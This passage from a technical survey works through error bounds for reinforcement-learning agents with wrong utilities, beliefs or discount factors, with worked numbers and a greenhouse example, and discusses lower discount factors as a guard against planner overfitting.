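If only the utility is wrong, b = 0 and the formula reduces to ε/(1 − γ), half the familiar 2ε/(1 − γ). If only the belief is wrong, the formula gives half the bound in Theorem 11. With both errors at 0.01, the limit for one policy is 50.25, against 49.75 for the belief error alone. The utility error could cause an error of 1 on its own, but here it adds only 0.5 because it matters only where the two futures still overlap.

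Lobel and Parr use their two-state example to prove that the formula is tight. They also show that the old lemma is the best straight-line approximation to it for very small errors. With b = 0.0001, the old limit is 0.99 and the new one is 0.98, so the improvement matters only for larger errors or longer horizons.

In their example, the belief error has the same effect as a lower discount factor. The model predicts a 1 per cent chance at each step of moving to a state where the agent earns nothing, so later utilities count for less. The effective discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, which halves the effective horizon.

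### Mistakes that fade

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to look for better ways to train models instead of tighter versions of the simulation lemma. But the formula is tight only when nothing more is known about the environment, and in many environments the effects of a small mistake fade.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, study agents that practise inside a learned model instead of the real environment. They assume that each action has one certain outcome, and they measure the model's error as the distance δ between the predicted next state and the actual one. Let g be the factor by which a small deviation in the state can grow in one step, including the effect of the agent's response to it. If a deviation changes the utility of a step by no more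 than its own size, their bound for one policy becomes

ε/(1 − γ) + γδ/((1 − γ)(1 − γg))

The bound requires γg to be less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a utility error of 0.01 contributes 1, and a prediction error of 0.01 contributes:

| Growth factor g | Error in value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 99 |

A wrong temperature forecast is about twice as harmful as a utility error of the same size if the greenhouse loses half of any excess warmth every minute, and 99 times as harmful if temperature deviations persist.

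Timor and colleagues tested the bound in 525 simulated cases, and it held in all of them. The bound was typically about 65 times the actual error, but in a few cases it was nearly exact.

They also calculate how to divide a budget between observations of what happens next and ratings of how good it is. Suppose both kinds of data cost the same, and each error starts at the same level and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. A designer would then minimise the bound by collecting about 21 observations per rating if deviations persist, but only 1.6 if they halve at every step. More expensive ratings would raise both figures.

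### A discount factor that is too low

Theorem 13 is about an agent whose utility function and beliefs are correct but whose discount factor γ is lower than the right one, γ*. Tětek and colleagues find its largest possible loss by solving an optimisation problem. Let dₜ be the expected utility of step t under the best policy minus the expected utility of that step under the agent's policy. Each dₜ lies between −1 and 1. Since the agent prefers its own policy when it discounts by γ,

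d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + … ≤ 0

The problem is to make the loss as large as possible under this condition:

loss = d₁ + γ*d₂ + γ*²d₃ + …

The correct discount factor gives later steps relatively more weight. The loss is therefore largest when the agent's policy has all its advantages early and the best policy has all its advantages late. In the worst case, the agent's policy earns 1 at every step up to some point and 0 afterwards, while the best policy does the reverse. (A single step in between may have an intermediate value.)

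The change comes after n steps, when the agent has used up half of its total discount weight, so γⁿ = 1/2. Solving for n gives n = −1/lg γ, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. For discount factors near 1, the largest loss is then approximately

(2γ*ⁿ − 1)/(1 − γ*), with n = −1/lg γ

The paper prints the exponent as 1/lg γ, without the minus sign. This must be a slip, because an agent with the correct discount factor (γ = γ*) loses nothing, but the printed exponent makes γ*ⁿ equal to 2 and the loss equal to 3/(1 − γ*). That is a loss of 300 when the most an agent can earn is 100. Restoring the minus sign makes γ*ⁿ equal to 1/2 and the loss 0. The exact formula in Theorem 13 is correct.

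For γ* = 0.99 and γ = 0.98, n is about 34.3 and the largest loss is 41.7. Suppose the greenhouse controller must choose between two crops. The fast one yields 1 a minute for 35 minutes and then nothing, and the slow one yields nothing for 35 minutes and then 1 a minute forever. With γ = 0.98, the fast crop appears to be worth 25.3 and the slow one 24.7, so the agent picks the fast one. With the correct discount factor of 0.99, the fast crop is worth 29.7 and the slow one 70.3, so the agent loses 40.7 by picking the fast one.

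The same method works for an agent that is too patient, whose worst mistake is to give up early utility for later gains. If the agent uses γ = 0.995 when the correct value is 0.99, it can lose about 50 units of discounted utility.

### Adding the errors together

Theorem 14 combines the bounds for an agent with several faults. If the agent cannot rewrite itself and its planning error is η, the theorem limits its loss to

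η + 2ε/(1 − γ) + [2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − b))] + (loss from discounting)

If the agent can rewrite itself, the bound contains a planning loss that can grow over time in place of η. For a perfect planner with γ = 0.98, γ* = 0.99 and errors of 0.01 in both utility and belief, the sum is 1 + 32.9 + 41.7 = 75.6.

Tětek and colleagues start their proof with a perfect agent, introduce the faults one at a time and add up the losses. They calculate the loss from discounting with γ*, but the losses from utility and belief errors with γ, and they do not explain why the sum bounds the loss under γ*.

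They remark that changing the agent's discount factor can sometimes improve the guarantee. Lowering γ reduces the term 2ε/(1 − γ) but increases the loss from discounting. If the agent's only other fault is its utility function and the discount factors are near 1, the sum of the two falls only when 2ε is greater than ln 2. The utility error ε must therefore be more than about 0.35, over a third of the whole utility scale. Even then the gain is small. With ε = 0.4 and γ* = 0.99, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9874 reduces the sum from 80 to 78.95, its lowest possible value.

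The example with two tied actions shows that even this gain does not exist. With ε = 0.4, the agent may take the worse action at every step, whatever its discount factor, and lose 80. At γ = 0.9874 this loss exceeds the limit of 78.95 given by the combined formula, so the formula is not a valid bound.

One can get a valid bound by putting both errors into a single optimisation problem. An agent with a wrong utility function can fall short of the best policy by up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in true utility discounted by γ. The discounted sum of the dₜ can therefore be as large as 2ε/(1 − γ), instead of at most 0. Solving the problem as before gives

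loss ≤ (2γ*ᵐ − 1)/(1 − γ*), where γᵐ = 1/2 + ε

When γ = γ*, this bound reduces to 2ε/(1 − γ*), the bound for utility errors alone. When γ = 0.98, γ* = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 43.1. Lowering γ makes m smaller, which makes the bound larger for any utility error below 1/2, so making the agent less patient only weakens the guarantee in that case.

### When a shorter horizon helps

When an agent's beliefs are wrong, using a discount factor γ lower than the true factor γ* can improve the guarantee. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, bound the combined loss from both errors. Utilities are never negative, so the agent's policy is worth at least as much under γ* as under γ. Its loss under γ* is therefore at most its loss under γ plus the amount by which the lower factor reduces the value of the best policy. That reduction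 is at most 1/(1 − γ*) − 1/(1 − γ).

Combining this with Theorem 11 for a belief error of 0.01 bounds the loss at 99.5 for γ = 0.99 and at about 82.4 for γ = 0.976. The lower γ improves the bound because compounding makes the loss from a small belief error grow roughly with the square of the effective horizon. The loss from a utility error grows only in proportion to the horizon, so shortening the horizon reduces that loss by no more than the loss it introduces.

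Jiang and colleagues connect this to overfitting, in which a learner fits accidental features of its data. A short horizon limits the number of policies that could be optimal. With ten states, two actions and known rewards, there are 1,024 possible policies. At γ = 0 only one can be optimal, barring ties, but for γ close enough to 1 at least 256 can be, depending on the transition probabilities. With fewer candidates, the agent is less likely to choose a policy that looks good only because of errors in the estimated model. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the number of candidates appears to grow gradually with γ, which makes the discount factor useful for controlling overfitting.

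This counting argument holds only if the utility function is known. If the rewards can vary as well, any policy can be optimal at any discount factor, so a short horizon no longer rules any out. Jiang and colleagues therefore use a different measure of complexity to derive a bound for agents that must also learn the rewards.

They tested the idea in 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions. The correct discount factor was 0.99, and the agent estimated both rewards and transition probabilities from 5 to 50 short runs. On average, the best discount factor for planning was well below 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data. A designer who does not know the best factor can choose it by cross-validation, planning with one part of the data and evaluating the resulting policy on another. In their tests, this came close to the best fixed factor for every amount of data.

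Petrik and Scherrer studied the same choice earlier, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, for agents that act on inaccurate tables of values. In the game Tetris, where every cleared line counts equally no matter when it is cleared, their algorithm cleared about 4,000 lines per game without discounting. With a discount factor between 0.84 and 0.88, it cleared just over 20,000.

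Petrik and Scherrer warn that standard error bounds, which seem to explain this, are very loose when the discount factor is near 1. Suppose that the correct factor is 0.99 and each approximation is off by up to 1 per cent of the largest possible value. The combined bound on the agent's loss is 19,800 if the agent also plans with 0.99, and falls to a minimum of 96.9 if it plans with 0.774. Since the agent can never lose more than 100, even this minimum guarantees almost nothing.

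Their other explanation is that approximation errors arise at every move in Tetris, while rewards come only when the player clears a line, which takes 2.5 moves on average. A lower discount factor can therefore reduce the effect of the errors more than it distorts the value of the rewards.

The loss from a short horizon depends on the environment, and the worst case in Theorem 13 may be far from typical. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, bound this loss for accurate models using features of the rewards and transition probabilities. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) points out that the feature used in one of these bounds does not depend on the agent's horizon. It proposes a replacement that falls to zero once the agent's discount factor exceeds the critical value above which the same policy is always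 best. An agent whose discount factor is above that value loses nothing by discounting too steeply.
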